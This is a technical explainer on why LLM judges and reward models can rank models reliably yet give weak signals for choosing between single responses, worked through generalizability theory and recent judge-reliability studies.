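# Why an evaluator that ranks models well can still be a poor reward signal

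## What is the difference between ranking models and rewarding responses?

An evaluator automatically scores language models' responses. Developers use evaluators both to rank models and to optimise responses. For ranking, an evaluator scores each model's answers to the same set of prompts (individual tasks or questions), and the model with the highest average comes first. For optimisation, it scores several answers to the same prompt, and either the user receives the highest-scoring answer or training makes answers like it more likely. Developers often use the same evaluator for both. It can rank models almost as people do and still be bad at telling which of two answers to a prompt is better, because averaging over hundreds of prompts hides mistakes that matter when comparing two answers.

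### Judges, reward models and verifiers

A judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions for assessing other models' responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints the instructions used for MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chat models. The instructions are to weigh qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, ignore the length and order of the two answers, give a brief explanation, and then name a winner or declare a tie. A developer can change the criteria just by rewriting the instructions.

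A reward model is a language model that its developers have retrained to output a single number. The training data are pairs. For each prompt, people or another model have compared two responses and labelled one "chosen" and the other "rejected", as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, explain. Training pushes the score of the chosen response above the score of the rejected one. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores r₁ and r₂ into the probability that a person would prefer the first response:

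P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of one point gives 73%. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding ten to every score doesn't change these percentages. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so this training doesn't determine whether a score of 3 for a poem is better or worse than a score of 3 for a piece of code.

A verifier marks a response correct or incorrect and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the final answer with the known one; for a programming task, it can run the code against tests. When a correct answer can take many forms, a language model can check the response against the known answer, so the same model may be a judge in one setting and a verifier in another. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement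 Learning from Human Feedback*, call trained reward models, rule-based checks and judges "proxy rewards" because each stands in for a true reward that nobody can compute directly.

An evaluator can score responses pointwise or pairwise. In pointwise scoring, it sees one response at a time and gives it a number, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise scoring, it sees two responses and picks the better one. Pointwise scores are convenient because any two can be compared later, but an evaluator that uses only a few distinct numbers will often give two different responses the same score. Pairwise scoring mostly avoids such ties, but the order of the responses can affect the result. In the comparisons that Anand (2026) analysed in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first.

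### What a leaderboard does with scores

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on the same set of prompts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes three that are common in published work on training. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn prompts, and a judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and the first version of Arena-Hard has 500. On both, the judge compares each answer with a fixed reference model's answer, and a model's score depends on how often its answers win.

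In the later Arena-Hard v2.0, a model answers 500 prompts. For each prompt, the judge compares the model's answer with a reference model's answer and returns one of five verdicts. It then repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order, to offset any preference for the first position. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) codes the verdicts from −2 to 2 and averages the two orders to get one score per prompt. Averaging these scores over all the prompts gives one score for the model.

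A judge can be quite inaccurate about individual answers and still rank models correctly, because a leaderboard relies on average scores over many prompts rather than the score for any single one. If a judge's score for one answer is typically off by two points, and its errors on different prompts are unrelated, the average of 500 scores is off by about 2/√500, or 0.09 points. Averaging does not remove errors that all lean the same way. A judge biased toward one model's style will overrate that model on every prompt, and adding more prompts will not help.

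### What best-of-n and training do with scores

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses to one prompt, the evaluator scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The model does not change. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives a small example in which four candidates have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector takes the 0.90. A judge that gives all four the same top score makes the choice random, so the expected quality drops to about 0.74. That judge may be right that all four answers are good, which would help it look accurate across a large set of prompts, but its scores can't be used to pick the best one.

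Reinforcement learning does change the model. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. The evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the better-scoring responses more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. This repeats with other prompts. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores come from a reward model trained on people's preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when they come from a verifier.

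A judge can also supply the reward. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions, with eight responses per prompt. In their standard set-up, the judge marks whether the response meets each criterion in a list written for that prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. They give an illustrative group of eight rewards: six of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. The average is 0.675, so training on this group would make the six responses at 0.8 somewhat more likely, the one at 0.6 slightly less likely and the one at 0 much less likely. It could not favour any of the top six over the others, however much they differed in quality. If all eight had received 0.8, the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

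When training compares each response's score with the average for its prompt, an error that raises every score for that prompt by the same amount does no harm, because the average rises equally. An error that scores a worse response above a better one does immediate harm by strengthening the wrong behaviour. Training combines many such comparisons, so some of the random error averages out over a long run. In best-of-n sampling, the user receives the highest-scoring response, so later comparisons can't correct an error in that choice.

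### An invented example

Suppose two models, A and B, each answer the same four prompts. Model A's answer is always better by two points on a ten-point scale. The judge scores some answers exactly two points too high and the rest exactly two points too low.

| Prompt | True quality, A | True quality, B | Judge's score, A | Judge's score, B | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 4 | A (right) |
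| 2 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 3 | A (right) |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | B (wrong) |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 | B (wrong) |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | |

The evaluator correctly ranks A ahead of B. It also gets both averages exactly right, because its errors on prompts 1 and 2 cancel its errors on prompts 3 and 4.

If the same judge chooses which answer a user sees for each prompt, it picks answers of true quality 8, 7, 4 and 5, an average of 6. Perfect selection would average 7, and tossing a coin for each prompt would also average 6, so the judge does no better than chance. Following the leaderboard and using model A for every prompt would have produced better answers. In best-of-n and reinforcement learning, however, the candidates normally come from a single model, so there is usually no stronger model to use instead.

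Results from real judges are less clear-cut, but they still show a gap between the two tasks. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on 4,000 head-to-head contests among nine models. On single contests, the median Cohen's kappa was 0.217, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When ranking the nine models, the median judge ordered 30 of the 36 possible pairs the same way as the voters. The low agreement on single contests is presumably due in part to the voters, who do not always agree with one another. Both medians missed thresholds that the study had set in advance, and one judge's ranking bore little relation to the human one.

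### Correlation, reliability and validity

Three terms from statistics and measurement recur in arguments about evaluators, and people often run them together.

Correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1 they follow a rising straight line exactly, and at 0 they have no linear relationship. In the invented example, the correlation between true quality and the judge's scores across all eight answers is 0.52. Landesberg writes that teams often take a correlation of about 0.5 as a sign that a judge is safe to optimise against, but in the example, choosing answers by the judge's scores was no better than a coin toss. The results were nearly as poor in Landesberg's own data, which cover 5,000 real prompts with four candidate answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, and selecting by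 them captured 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

A score is reliable to the extent that another measurement would agree with it. This depends on what changes between the two measurements, which might be only the run, with the same judge scoring the same answers again, or might be the judge or the set of prompts. It depends just as much on the size of the differences being measured. A bathroom scale that errs by half a kilogram is reliable for telling adults apart but too imprecise for weighing letters. Similarly, a judge has one reliability for telling models apart by their averages over a given number of prompts and another for telling apart two answers to the same prompt, and these can differ greatly.

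A judge is valid if its scores track the quality that people care about. A perfectly consistent judge can still be wrong. If the invented judge returned the same scores on every rerun, it would choose the worse answer to prompts 3 and 4 every time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found real examples among 21 judges. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs, but both strongly favoured answers in one position. Every pair was shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose the first position half the time. These two were off by 19 and 12.5 percentage points. Reliability is therefore necessary, since scores that change at random cannot track quality, but it is not sufficient, since steady scores may be tracking something else.

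### Why the distinction matters in practice

Lambert recounts that the success of language-model judges in evaluations such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard led many developers to use them in place of reward models to create and use preference data. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) lists RLHF alongside benchmarking and application evaluation as an ordinary use of language-model scoring. This can become circular when a model trains on an evaluator's scores and is then tested on a leaderboard that also relies on a judge. *RRC* (2026), which trains models against reward models, describes AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v2 and a similar benchmark called WildBench as the common tests for models trained this way.

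Zhang and colleagues observe that existing work often turns a judge's verdicts directly into rewards with little attention to how good the verdicts are. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) tests what it calls an unvalidated assumption, that a judge able to evaluate an output can also guide its improvement. The task was converting images of tables into web markup, where the right answer is known. A model produced eight successive versions of each table. Across two sets of tables, no rule for choosing a version by the judge's score did better on both sets than always keeping the first version.

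An evaluator that ranks models well can sometimes also provide a useful reward. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a system that writes scoring criteria automatically, and reports using those criteria first for evaluation and then as the reward for training a model on 1,204 medical prompts. An evaluation on 500 other prompts, using criteria written by experts, supported the value of that reward. Success with one tool and failure with another is what one would expect if ranking models and rewarding responses require different things of an evaluator. A developer cannot tell from a leaderboard result alone whether an evaluator will work as a reward.

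Anyone who wants to use a judge as a reward therefore needs to know when its agreement with people on a leaderboard justifies trusting it on single responses, and how reliable a reward must be before optimising against it improves a model. Generalizability theory, the branch of measurement statistics that splits the variation in scores by source, provides common terms for both questions.

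## How does generalizability theory separate prompts, responses and judges?

Judges' scores vary because some models are better than others, some prompts are easier, some answers happen to turn out well, and judges disagree. Generalizability theory estimates how much of the variation comes from each source. Simple arithmetic on these estimates then gives the reliability of the scores for ranking models and, separately, for choosing between two responses to the same prompt.

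### From one error term to several

Generalizability theory comes from educational and psychological testing. Its predecessor, classical test theory, treats an observed score as a true score plus a single error term. In the 1960s the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues divided that error into separate sources. They presented the idea in a 1963 paper, *Theory of Generalizability*, and at full length in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Most researchers date the theory from the book, according to Brennan and Liao's *Generalizability Theory References* (2020).

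*An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, Brennan's tutorial for the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), explains the theory with an invented writing test. Each student writes an essay on each of several prompts, and each of several raters marks every essay. The students are the object of measurement, meaning that the scores should show the differences between them. Prompts and raters are facets, which are sources of variation that nobody wants to measure but nobody can avoid, since someone has to pick particular prompts and raters. A student's universe score, which replaces the true score, is the average the student would get over every prompt and rater the investigator would accept.

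The first of two stages is a generalizability study, or G study, in which the investigator collects scores and estimates a variance component for each source of variation. For one essay marked by one rater, Brennan's figures are 0.25 for students, 0.06 for prompts, 0.02 for raters, 0.15 for student by prompt, 0.04 for student by rater, zero for prompt by rater, and 0.12 for everything left over. The "by" terms are interactions. Student by prompt is large when students who do well on one prompt do badly on another, and student by rater is large when raters disagree about which students are better.

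In a decision study, or D study, the investigator uses these components to predict how a planned test would perform. Suppose it will have three prompts and two raters. Averaging shrinks the errors, so the investigator divides student by prompt by three, student by rater by two, and the leftover term by six:

relative error = 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09

The student component stays at 0.25, because averaging over prompts and raters does not make students more alike. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in observed differences that reflects real differences between students:

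generalizability coefficient = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74

The components for prompts and raters do not appear in this calculation, because a hard prompt or a strict rater lowers every student's score equally and doesn't change their order. Both matter if the test has a pass mark, since a student could fail because the prompts happened to be hard. For such decisions the theory uses a second figure, the dependability index, which adds 0.06/3 for prompts and 0.02/2 for raters to the error. The error becomes 0.12 and the index is 0.25/0.37, or 0.68. The generalizability coefficient is for comparing scores with each other, and the dependability index is for comparing them with a fixed standard.

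Separating the sources of error helps an investigator plan a longer test. With six prompts instead of three, Brennan's coefficient rises to 0.82. The classical formula for lengthening a test gives 0.85, which is too high because it assumes that extra prompts reduce all the error, when they don't reduce the error from raters disagreeing about students.

Brennan's design is crossed: the same two raters mark every essay on every prompt. If each prompt had its own pair of raters, so that raters were nested within prompts, the test would use six raters, more of their disagreement would average out, and the coefficient would be 0.76.

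The coefficient also depends on whether a facet is random or fixed. The calculations above treat prompts and raters as random, because another round of the test could use different ones. If the investigator will always use the same three prompts and cares only about how well students write on those, prompts are a fixed facet. A student's knack for these particular prompts is then part of what the test measures. The student-by-prompt variance counts as signal instead of error, and the coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88 even though the scores are the same. The higher coefficient applies only to these three prompts, so it gives no grounds for predicting how students would do on others.

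### The parts of a judge's score

The same method carries over to language models. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, puts models in the place of students, benchmark items in the place of essay prompts, and human or automated judges in the place of raters. It treats differences between a model's answers to the same prompt as run-to-run noise, which an evaluator should average away. For a leaderboard that makes sense. But those differences are what best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning work with, so a model of scores that covers both uses needs a separate term for the individual response:

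score = μ + S + P + SP + J + JS + JP + R + JR + E

Here μ is the overall average, and J is a judge's general leniency or strictness. The table explains the other terms and gives each an invented share of the variance in single scores.

| Source | What it captures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System (S) | Some models write better answers on average | 0.05 |
| Prompt (P) | Some prompts get higher scores whichever model answers | 0.40 |
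| System by prompt (SP) | A model is unusually strong or weak on a particular prompt | 0.04 |
| Judge by system (JS) | A judge favours one model's answers on every prompt | 0.005 |
| Judge by prompt (JP) | A judge is unusually generous or strict on a particular prompt | 0.055 |
| Response (R) | One answer is better or worse than the same model's usual answer to that prompt | 0.15 |
| Judge by response (JR) | A judge likes a particular answer more or less than other judges do | 0.18 |
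| Call noise (E) | The same judge scores the same answer differently on another call | 0.12 |

The shares add up to 1 because the theory assumes the effects are uncorrelated. For simplicity, the example sets J to zero and leaves out the possibility that a judge favours one model on a particular prompt.

Systems, prompts and judges are crossed if every system answers every prompt and every judge scores every answer. Responses are nested within each combination of system and prompt. The third answer that model A writes to prompt 7 has no counterpart among model B's answers, so an average score for "response 3" across systems and prompts would be meaningless.

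### Reliability for ranking models

For a leaderboard, systems are the object of measurement. Suppose each system answers the same 500 prompts once, and one judge scores each answer once. The system component, 0.05, is the signal. The prompt and judge-by-prompt components cancel when systems are compared, because every system faces the same prompts and the same judge. The other components are error, and most of them average out over the 500 prompts. The judge-by-system component does not, because it is the same on every prompt.

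relative error = (0.04 + 0.15 + 0.18 + 0.12)/500 + 0.005 = 0.00598

generalizability coefficient = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.00598) = 0.89

With a single prompt the coefficient would be 0.09, so the high coefficient at 500 prompts comes almost entirely from averaging over them. Adding more prompts would help little, because the judge's favouritism makes up more than four-fifths of the remaining error. Another 500 prompts would raise the coefficient only to 0.90, while a second judge on the original 500 would raise it to 0.94.

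If a developer instead wants to know whether a system's average clears a fixed mark, say 7 out of 10, the dependability index applies. The prompt and judge-by-prompt effects no longer cancel, but averaging over 500 prompts shrinks their variance to almost nothing, and the index is 0.88. A judge's general leniency (J) could matter far more. If J had a variance of 0.02 rather than zero, the ranking would be equally reliable, but the index would fall to 0.65, and adding prompts could never raise it above 0.67.

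### Reliability for choosing between responses

In best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, the scores have to show differences between responses that one policy gives to the same prompt, so the responses become the object of measurement. Generalizability theory allows this. Brennan mentions studies of schools that measure classes instead of students, and Cardinet, Tourneur and Allal argued in a 1976 paper, *The Symmetry of Generalizability Theory*, that any source of variation can be the object of measurement.

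All the candidate responses come from the same policy and answer the same prompt, so anything that depends only on the system and the prompt shifts all their scores equally. The same is true of any tendency of the judge to favor or penalize that system or prompt. These terms, which make up 0.55 of the variance in the example, cancel when the responses are compared. The response term, which reflects whether the system happened to write a better or worse answer than usual, was a source of error on the leaderboard but is the signal here.

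| Source | Share | Ranking systems | Choosing between one policy's responses to a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 0.05 | Signal | Cancels |
| Prompt | 0.40 | Cancels | Cancels |
| System by prompt | 0.04 | Error, shrinks with more prompts | Cancels |
| Judge by system | 0.005 | Error, shrinks only with more judges | Cancels |
| Judge by prompt | 0.055 | Cancels | Cancels |
| Response | 0.15 | Error, shrinks with more prompts | Signal |
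| Judge by response | 0.18 | Error, shrinks with more prompts or judges | Error, shrinks only with more judges |
| Call noise | 0.12 | Error, shrinks with more prompts, judges or calls | Error, shrinks with more judges or calls |

With one judge and one call per response, the coefficient is:

0.15 / (0.15 + 0.18 + 0.12) = 0.15/0.45 = 0.33

So the same judge has a reliability of 0.89 for ranking systems and 0.33 for comparing two responses from the same system. If the effects follow normal distributions, a reliability of 0.33 means that the judge gives the higher score to the better response about 70% of the time, where "better" means better in the average opinion of all acceptable judges. A reliability of 0.89 means that the leaderboard puts two randomly chosen systems in the right order about 89% of the time.

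Asking the same judge again helps only a little. Repeated calls average out the call noise, but the judge's own taste in responses comes back every time, so even unlimited calls raise the coefficient only to 0.15/0.33, or 0.45. Different judges have different tastes, and averaging over them shrinks both kinds of error. With eight judges and one call each, the coefficient is:

0.15 / (0.15 + 0.30/8) = 0.80

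Eight calls to one judge would reach only 0.43, compared with 0.80 for one call to each of eight judges. The 0.80 figure assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Eight versions of one model would probably share many biases, so the gain would be smaller.

Adding prompts does not make the choice between two responses to the same prompt more reliable, because scores on other prompts don't show which of the two is better.

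The coefficient also depends on which models wrote the responses. Tests of judges often pair answers from different models, so real differences between the models add to the signal. In the example, the signal would be 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.24, the error 0.005 + 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.305, and the coefficient 0.44. A developer who measured the judge on such pairs would overestimate how well it separates one policy's own responses.

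### Estimating the components

Nobody observes the components directly. The traditional way to estimate them is analysis of variance, which compares how far the averages spread out with how far they would spread out by error alone. The calculation is short enough to do by hand for three responses to one prompt and two judges:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 9 | 7 | 8 |
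| Response B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Response C | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The response averages differ from the overall average by 2, 0 and −2, and the squares of these differences add up to 8. Multiplying that sum by the number of judges (2) gives 16, and dividing by the number of responses minus one (also 2) gives a mean square for responses of 8.

The residual mean square measures disagreement that neither the response's average nor the judge's average explains. Each score's residual is the score minus the response's average and the judge's average, plus the overall average. The residuals are 0 for both of response A's scores and 1 or −1 for the other four, so their squares add up to 4. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (2 − 1) gives a residual mean square of 2.

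Even if the three responses were equally good, disagreement and noise would make their averages differ. In expectation, the mean square for responses equals the residual variance plus the number of judges times the response variance. Solving for the response variance gives:

response variance = (8 − 2)/2 = 3

The residual variance is 2, so the coefficient is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.60 for one judge and 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 for the average of both. Judge 1 scores two points higher than judge 2 on average, which doesn't affect either coefficient.

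With more facets, the same subtraction has more terms. In an exercise in Brennan's tutorial, 100 students answer five prompts and six raters mark every answer. The mean squares are 6.20 for students, 1.60 for student by prompt, 0.26 for student by rater and 0.16 for the residual. The student component is (6.20 − 1.60 − 0.26 + 0.16)/30, or 0.15. The formula adds the residual back because subtracting both interactions removes it twice.

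Three responses are far too few for a trustworthy estimate, so a real study would pool the results from many prompts. In small samples, the subtraction can produce a negative estimate, although a true variance can't be negative. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides, notes that analysts often set such estimates to zero. Many now use restricted maximum likelihood instead, which fits all the components at once and is available in standard software.

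### What a design cannot identify

A G study can separate two sources of variance only if its data vary one without the other. The residual in the small example mixes the judge-by-response interaction with call noise, because each judge scored each response once. A score of 2 for response C might mean that judge 2 consistently scores that response low, or it might be a chance result that a second call would correct. The distinction matters to a developer choosing between paying for more calls and paying for more judges.

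A more serious gap in leaderboard data is that each system usually answers each prompt only once, so nobody can tell whether a good answer shows that the system is strong on that prompt or that it got lucky with that response. The system-by-prompt and response components merge into one, which in the invented example would be 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19. This is harmless for the leaderboard, since both parts are errors that shrink with the number of prompts, but it hides the response variance, which is the signal a reward needs. Suppose the true split were 0.17 for system by prompt and 0.02 for response. The leaderboard coefficient would be unchanged at 0.89, but the coefficient for choosing between responses would be 0.02/0.32, or 0.06. Leaderboard scores with one response per system and prompt fit both splits equally well, so no analysis of them can show which one is true.

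Analyses of judges can have the same gap. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges classify the safety of 141 answers that four models gave to 36 prompts. The judges scored every answer many times, under five wordings of the instructions and three temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's output is). Disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for 44% of the variance, the largest share. An item here is a prompt together with one model's answer to it, so the 44% combines judges' disagreements about prompts, models and individual responses. Only the disagreements about individual responses would affect a choice between one model's responses to a prompt.

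Using a single judge causes another kind of confusion. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls it "the problem of one". When a study has only one condition of a facet, that facet disappears from the analysis and its interactions merge with other terms. In the invented example, suppose a developer asks one judge to score each response several times and computes the reliability of a single call. The judge's taste in responses stays the same throughout, so the analysis counts it as part of the signal:

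(0.15 + 0.18) / (0.15 + 0.18 + 0.12) = 0.73

The developer would report 0.73 instead of 0.33. The same mistake matters much less on the leaderboard, where it raises 0.89 to 0.98, because the judge's bias toward whole systems is small.

Whether 0.73 is a mistake depends on the judge universe, the set of judges to which the figure is meant to apply. The figure is correct for someone who wants to know how well one call predicts this judge's average score over many calls, because the judge is then a fixed facet. Messing treats the choice of model as fixed because researchers pick models deliberately and there is no meaningful population to sample from. That is a fair objection to calling judges "random". But a developer who uses a judge as a reward normally wants better responses, not responses that suit one judge's preferences, and could have picked any of several plausible judges. For that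 purpose, the judge's individual preferences are a source of error, and treating the judge as random includes them in the error estimate.

More data of the same kind do not solve the problem. Brennan describes a testing organisation that calls its essay marking highly reliable because two raters' marks correlate well in many separate analyses, each using a different single prompt. Each analysis mixes a student's ability with the student's luck on one prompt, so averaging the analyses only gives a more precise estimate of the same overstated reliability. A single-judge study would have the same flaw even with another thousand prompts.

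Brennan also discusses automated essay-scoring programs, which are in a similar position to reward models. Such a program learns from a particular set of marked essays, and a different set from the same population might have produced a program that scores differently. A study with one trained program can't separate the program's merits from the effects of the particular essays it was trained on. Developers of reward models could measure these effects by training several models on different samples of preference data and treating the training sample as a facet. Brennan adds that the usual comparison between a program and human raters is unfair to the humans, because it counts their disagreements as error but treats the program's scores as error-free.

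The solution is a second, smaller study with at least two conditions of every facet that matters. For a judge that will serve as a reward, this means at least two policy responses to each prompt, two judges, and two calls to each judge per response. The study doesn't need to cover every prompt on the leaderboard, because it is only meant to separate the components.

Even a study that includes every facet can't detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge in the universe prefers longer answers, the response component includes that preference as signal. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter makes the same point about position bias, and warns that agreement between judges doesn't protect against a bias they share. Finding such errors requires an outside reference, such as known correct answers or careful human ratings.

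### Reliability statistics from a single judge

Some teams now report reliability statistics from classical test theory for their judges, and most of these statistics need only one judge and no correct answers. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested three of them on 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten facts, and Zhu built each answer to include a random selection of them, so the correct verdict on every fact was known. Many of the missing facts had a decoy in their place, a sentence on the same topic with different content. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each fact was present.

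The judge returned usable verdicts for 180 of the answers and got 4.7% of those verdicts wrong. Nearly all the errors were lenient. It marked 10.4% of the missing facts as present, but only 0.1% of the present facts as missing.

Zhu first computed KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, a common measure of how consistently the items on a yes-or-no test rank the people who take it. According to NCME, it is identical to the generalizability coefficient for a design that crosses people with items. In Zhu's data, the answers take the place of people and the facts take the place of items, and there is no facet for the judge. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. It therefore doesn't measure the judge's reliability, since a perfect judge would score about the same.

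The match was partly luck, as Zhu acknowledges. With usable answers to only 13 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to 0.07. If the judge had made errors at the same rates but independently, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47. Instead, the errors were clustered, with several on the same answer, which raised the coefficient again. Repeated leniency makes an answer look better, so the judge's errors look like real differences between answers. The judge-by-response effect is therefore confounded with the response effect, as in Brennan's problem of one.

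In Zhu's simulation, KR-20 depended strongly on how much the answers differed in the share of facts they contained. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, KR-20 was about 0.01 when all the answers had the same expected share and 0.68 when they varied most. KR-20 was about the same for a judge with a 20% error rate on varied answers (0.457) as for a judge with a 10% error rate on more similar ones (0.451).

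Zhu criticises a paper by Choi and colleagues because its reliability threshold ignores this dependence on the responses. Their method varies the judge's instructions, but they take a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to be a judge. The same judge could fall below 0.7 just because the responses it scored were more similar. Responses from one policy to one prompt are likely to be more similar than those in most test sets, so a judge that passes on a varied test set could still be unreliable as a reward.

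The other two statistics are easy to mistake for accuracy. One is a version of the dependability index for decisions with a pass mark. Zhu tested pass marks of four, five, six and seven facts. The judge correctly passed or failed 90% to 96% of answers, but the index ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. When calculated from the correct verdicts, which make every decision right by definition, the index ranged from 0.54 to 0.68. The index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, so it is low when many answers lie close to the mark, even if the judge places all of them on the right side.

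The other, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, treats the ten facts on a checklist as a sample from a larger pool and counts sampling variation as error. It gave even the correct verdicts an accuracy of only 0.75 to 0.85. The measure is useful for estimating whether an answer would pass with a different checklist, but a developer who wants to know whether the judge applied this checklist correctly needs to compare its verdicts directly with the correct ones.

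Zhu used one judge and one fairly mechanical task, so the 4.7% error rate is weak evidence about judges in general. The statistical argument doesn't depend on that rate, because a design that never varies the judge can't assign any variance to it. Zhu recommends that teams with correct verdicts for some of their data also compute every coefficient on those verdicts, and report how often the judge wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly rejects.

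Teams without correct verdicts can at least vary the judge's instructions. Zhu's proposed study would have the same judge score 210 responses under three wordings, with wording as a facet. Repeating a single wording would not show whether the judge is good. In an earlier pilot with 20 responses, the judge gave identical scores on both runs, so its repeat reliability was perfect, but a bad judge could achieve that too. In simulations, the study with three wordings recovered the effect of wording on average, even for a judge whose scores never changed under a given wording. Single studies were much less dependable. For that judge, the dependability index averaged 0.87, but individual simulated studies commonly ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. Three wordings are enough to show that wording affects the scores, but a team needs more to estimate how much.

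## How reliably do judges rank models?

When models differ widely in ability, the best judges order more than nine in ten pairs the same way human voters do. Judges are much less reliable on models of similar quality, which developers most often need to compare. Using more prompts makes the rankings more reliable, but only up to a point.

### Agreement with human rankings

Most tests compare a judge's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt and vote between two anonymous models' answers. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match by taking the share of model pairs they put in the same order and subtracting the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, unrelated ones have a tau near 0, and a tau of 0.8 means that the rankings agree on the order of 90% of pairs.

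In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) had each of 48 evaluators score 63 systems' responses to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. Eight were reward models. The other 40 came from using ten language models as judges in four ways each: giving a score from 0 to 100, choosing a label from "very bad" to "very good", answering yes or no to whether the response was good (with the probability of "yes" as the score), and comparing the response with a fixed model's.

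The highest tau was 0.83, from Qwen2.5-72B with verbal labels, which means it ordered about 91% of model pairs as humans did. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. The scoring format mattered a lot. Mistral Large reached 0.81 with verbal labels but at most 0.73 with yes-or-no probabilities, and one way of combining those probabilities gave only 0.36.

Gera and colleagues also looked for favouritism by comparing each system's win rate under a judge with its win rate among people. Most judges strongly favoured Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Some judges favoured their own model's answers, though not consistently. Judges with larger biases for or against particular systems tended to rank models worse (a correlation of −0.56). Many judges also exaggerated the gaps between models. Where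 people preferred the stronger model about 80% of the time, one Llama judge tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. This exaggeration doesn't change the models' order, and the judges that exaggerated most tended to rank better. The voters and the judges saw different prompts, which may account for some of the disagreement.

Newer judges aren't always better. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* compared five judges with voters who saw the same answers from nine systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the voters' order on 34 of the 36 pairs of systems, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each matched on 30. GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning switched off, matched on 21, where chance would give 18. A majority vote of all five judges matched on 32, fewer than either of the two best judges alone. The larger Claude models may have applied different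 standards from casual voters rather than worse ones, but the results don't show which.

Collecting more verdicts did not make the weaker judges reliable. In 23 pairs of systems, the voters preferred one system by at least 60 to 40. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably picked the voters' favourite in 22 of these pairs. Luna did not do so reliably in 16 of them, even at the largest sample sizes tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair.

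### The single-judge ceiling

Anand measured how much adding prompts can reduce a leaderboard's error. The study used 42 systems (14 models, each run under three prompt configurations). Nine judges scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the whole project collected about 350,000 judgments. The prompts came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a fourth set that Anand built. For that set, a separate judge scored five systems on 71 candidate prompts, and Anand kept the 38 that separated the systems most. Anand tested a slightly different group of systems on those 38 prompts.

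At first, the service that ran the judges answered 99.8% of the repeated calls with a saved copy of the earlier reply, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

With p prompts, j judges and r calls to each judge per answer, the error in comparing systems is:

relative error = (system by prompt)/p + (judge by system)/j + (judge by system by prompt)/(p × j) + (call noise)/(p × j × r)

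Each system answered each prompt once, so the system-by-prompt term includes the luck of the individual response. With one judge, every term except judge by system shrinks towards zero as p grows. The generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in observed differences that reflects real ones, therefore approaches a limit:

single-judge ceiling = system variance / (system variance + judge-by-system variance)

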